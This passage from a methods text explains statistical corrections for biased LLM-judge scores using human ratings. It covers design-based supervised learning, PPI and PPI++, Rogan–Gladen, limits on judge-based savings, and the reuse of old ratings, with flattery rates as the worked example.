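A related method keeps each correction attached to the reply it came from. In Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, this is design-based supervised learning, which they developed for social scientists who label documents automatically and then run a regression on the labels. Every document gets a corrected label:

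corrected label = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) / probability of human rating

Documents that no human rated keep their predicted label. The prediction can be the judge's score or come from a second model that predicts the human label from the judge's score and other information. Egami and colleagues train that second model on one part of the human sample and apply it to another, so it never predicts labels it was trained on.

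Suppose people rate 100 of 2,000 warm replies, chosen at random, so each reply has a 0.05 probability of being rated. If the judge gives one of those replies a 6 and people give it a 4, its corrected label is 6 + (4 − 6) / 0.05, or −34. Dividing by 0.05 counts the judge's error 20 times because each rated reply represents 20 replies, so the corrected label is meaningless for a single reply. When every reply has the same chance of a human rating and the prediction is the judge's score, the average of the corrected labels equals the average from prediction-powered inference.

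Comparing corrected labels between conditions automatically gives each condition its own correction. Replies can also have different probabilities of being sampled for human rating, as long as the staff know each probability and none is zero. For example, people could rate half of the replies that the judge rated most flattering and 2% of the rest.

Egami and colleagues also show that even highly accurate labels need the correction. In one simulation, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

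### How many human ratings to collect

If the judge–human differences have a standard deviation of s in both conditions, and people rate n replies in each, the correction contributes a standard error of

s × √(2/n)

to the effect. With s = 1 point, 100 ratings per condition leave a standard error of about 0.14, and 400 leave 0.07. Halving the error always takes four times as many ratings.

The judge's averages also add some uncertainty. With 2,000 replies and 100 human ratings per condition, and scores that have a standard deviation of 2, the total standard error is 0.155. The corrected effect in the example above is 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 2.3. The judge's raw effect of 3.0 is far outside that interval.

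To plan a study, the staff can solve the formula for the number of ratings. For the correction alone, a margin of half a point either way requires about 31 ratings per condition, a quarter of a point requires 123, and a tenth of a point requires 768. A pilot of 20 or 30 ratings per condition gives a rough value of s.

Having people rate both replies to the same prompt also makes the correction more precise. Some prompts lead the judge to overrate flattery in both conditions, and those errors cancel within a pair. If the judge–human differences for the two replies have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error with 100 pairs is 0.10 instead of 0.14.

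Using the judge reduces the number of human ratings needed only if those ratings vary more than the judge–human differences do. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 2 within each condition, 100 per condition would give a standard error of 0.28 without the judge, and reaching 0.14 would take 400. Using the judge then reduces the number of human ratings needed by about three quarters. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of only 1, the same as the judge–human differences, 100 per condition give a standard error of 0.14 on their own, and the judge provides no saving. If the differences vary more than the human ratings do, the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on the human ratings alone.

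### Tuning the correction

A tuned version of prediction-powered inference, from *PPI++* (2023), avoids that last outcome by giving the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

corrected average = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on the other replies − judge's average on the sample)

This is the human average alone when λ = 0 and the original method when λ = 1. When the judge has scored many more replies than people have, the best λ is roughly the slope of human ratings on judge scores. It is near zero for a judge whose scores are mostly noise, and it can exceed 1 for a consistent judge whose scores span a narrower range than people's. According to *PPI++*, the tuned version is essentially never worse than either method it combines.

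The table shows how many human ratings per condition, combined with the judge's scores, would match the precision of 400 human ratings alone. The figures are for a judge whose scores vary as much as people's and that has scored a very large number of replies.

| Correlation between judge and people within a condition | Original method | Tuned method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 560 | 364 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 300 |
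| 0.7 | 240 | 204 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 76 |

With the ENEM judges' correlations of 0.47 to 0.56, the tuned method would need 22% to 31% fewer human ratings. The reduction depends on the correlation within each condition, not the correlation across both.

Chen and colleagues compared these methods with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. They proved that, for yes/no verdicts, no standard method is more precise in large samples than the tuned one. In their simulations, the tuned method's intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the original method's. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned method's. The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse because it uses the human sample only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to estimate the true rate directly.

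For scores on a longer scale, one λ may not be enough. The human rating might rise by one point when the judge's score goes from 2 to 3, but by three points when it goes from 4 to 5. Chen and colleagues recommend estimating the average human rating at each judge score and using that instead of the score. When they simulated a curved relationship like this, every correction still gave valid intervals, but this method gave the narrowest.

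They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals, using about 10% of the votes as the human sample. The average 90% intervals for a win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method, 35 to 44 with the original method and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. The comparison leaves out the simplest method, which is to use the human votes alone. By the usual formula for a percentage, 41 to 49 votes give an interval 23 to 26 points wide. The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were too weak on this task to save any human work, with values of q1 + q0 between 1.14 and 1.46.

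### A limit on the savings

No amount of automated scoring can make up for a low correlation. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for yes/no outcomes, a judge can stretch a random human sample by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − correlation²)

This limit applies to every unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box. Dorner and colleagues proved that the factor is at most 2 when the judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates. Even unlimited verdicts from the judge then reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

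If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that marks every answer correct will agree with the truth 90% of the time, but it is useless because it never identifies a wrong answer. A real judge with 90% agreement may identify some of the wrong answers, but it still makes as many mistakes as there are wrong answers.

The same judge can therefore be much less useful for a better model. By the formula, a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity makes the human sample as informative as one 2.7 times as large when 40% of replies are flattering, but only 1.3 times as large when 5% are. As models improve and failures become rarer, a judge has to improve too, or it will save fewer human ratings.

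Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench. The factor stayed below 2 except when the strongest models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts raised the factor a little, bringing it just above 2 for Llama 3 70B as well. Judges have improved greatly since 2024, but so have the models they grade, and the limit depends on how strong the judge is relative to the model it grades.

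The limit of 2 does not apply when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 4. Spotting flattery may well be easier than avoiding it, since the judge only has to recognize praise that is already written. There is less reason to expect such an advantage when the judge is checking a difficult proof.

### Human ratings from other models or prompts

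Teams often want to reuse old human ratings because new ones are expensive. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reused human ratings of feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback, and the same models judged whether each piece was valid. People checked the feedback from six of the models, and the checks for five of those six took about 200 hours.

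The judges recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but usually caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with exactly those rates has a slope of 0.21, so a real ten-point increase in the share of valid feedback would appear as an increase of about two points. The worst judge's estimate of one model's share of valid feedback was off by 17.6 points. Marking feedback invalid whenever at least four of the fourteen judges rejected it reduced the largest error to 2.8 points.

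Jain and colleagues then fitted the earlier formula for yes/no verdicts to all 196 combinations of judge and model at once. The regression estimates each model's true share of valid feedback and each judge's two error rates, and the human-checked models constrain these estimates. Without any human labels, the regression's largest error averaged 15.8 points. With one human-checked model, it did about as well as the four-judge veto, and with five, its error fell to 1.2 points.

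That last figure is less impressive than it looks, partly because each test fitted the regression on five of the six checked models, so the "largest" error was the error for the one model left. The true shares were also very similar, with five of the six between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing that the sixth model matched the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points on average. The regression roughly halves that error without any human labels for the new model, but it assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every model, which was false in Fiedler's biology example.

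Old ratings can mislead in two ways. First, the quality may be more or less common in the old replies than in the new ones, even if the judge's error rates are the same. The judge with q1 = 0.7 and q0 = 0.8 flags 40% of the warm replies, which matches the true rate, so its average error there is zero. If people rated only warm replies and the staff subtracted that average error from the control rate, the control rate would stay at 30%, ten points too high. Correcting it with the sensitivity and specificity from the same warm sample would give 20%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, only the correction by sensitivity and specificity remained unbiased when the human sample and the test set had different true rates. That correction is less precise than the tuned method, but the tuned method's extra precision does not help if the human sample doesn't represent the replies being corrected.

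The other problem is that the new replies may be harder to rate correctly than those in the human sample, and then no version of the correction works. Suppose the human sample contains only factual questions, on which the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. The staff apply those values to requests for feedback, on which the judge's actual sensitivity (q1) is 0.7 and specificity (q0) is 0.8. The correction turns observed rates of 40% and 30% into 39% and 28%, a gap of 11 points when the true gap is 20. The interval around the 11 points would look reasonable because it would allow for the size of the human sample but not for the change of prompts.

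If the human sample includes every type of prompt but in the wrong proportions, the staff can correct each condition within each type, then weight the types by their shares in the test set. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly lets a judge's error rates differ between groups of outputs. Both approaches need some human ratings in each group. Egami and colleagues' method likewise excludes entirely new kinds of document, because there is no valid correction for a document that had no chance of a human rating.

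For a new type of prompt, a small new sample of human ratings is therefore more useful than a large old one. If the differences between judge and human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, 30 new human ratings per condition give a standard error of 0.26 points, which is small enough to distinguish a true effect of 2 points from the judge's estimate of 3.
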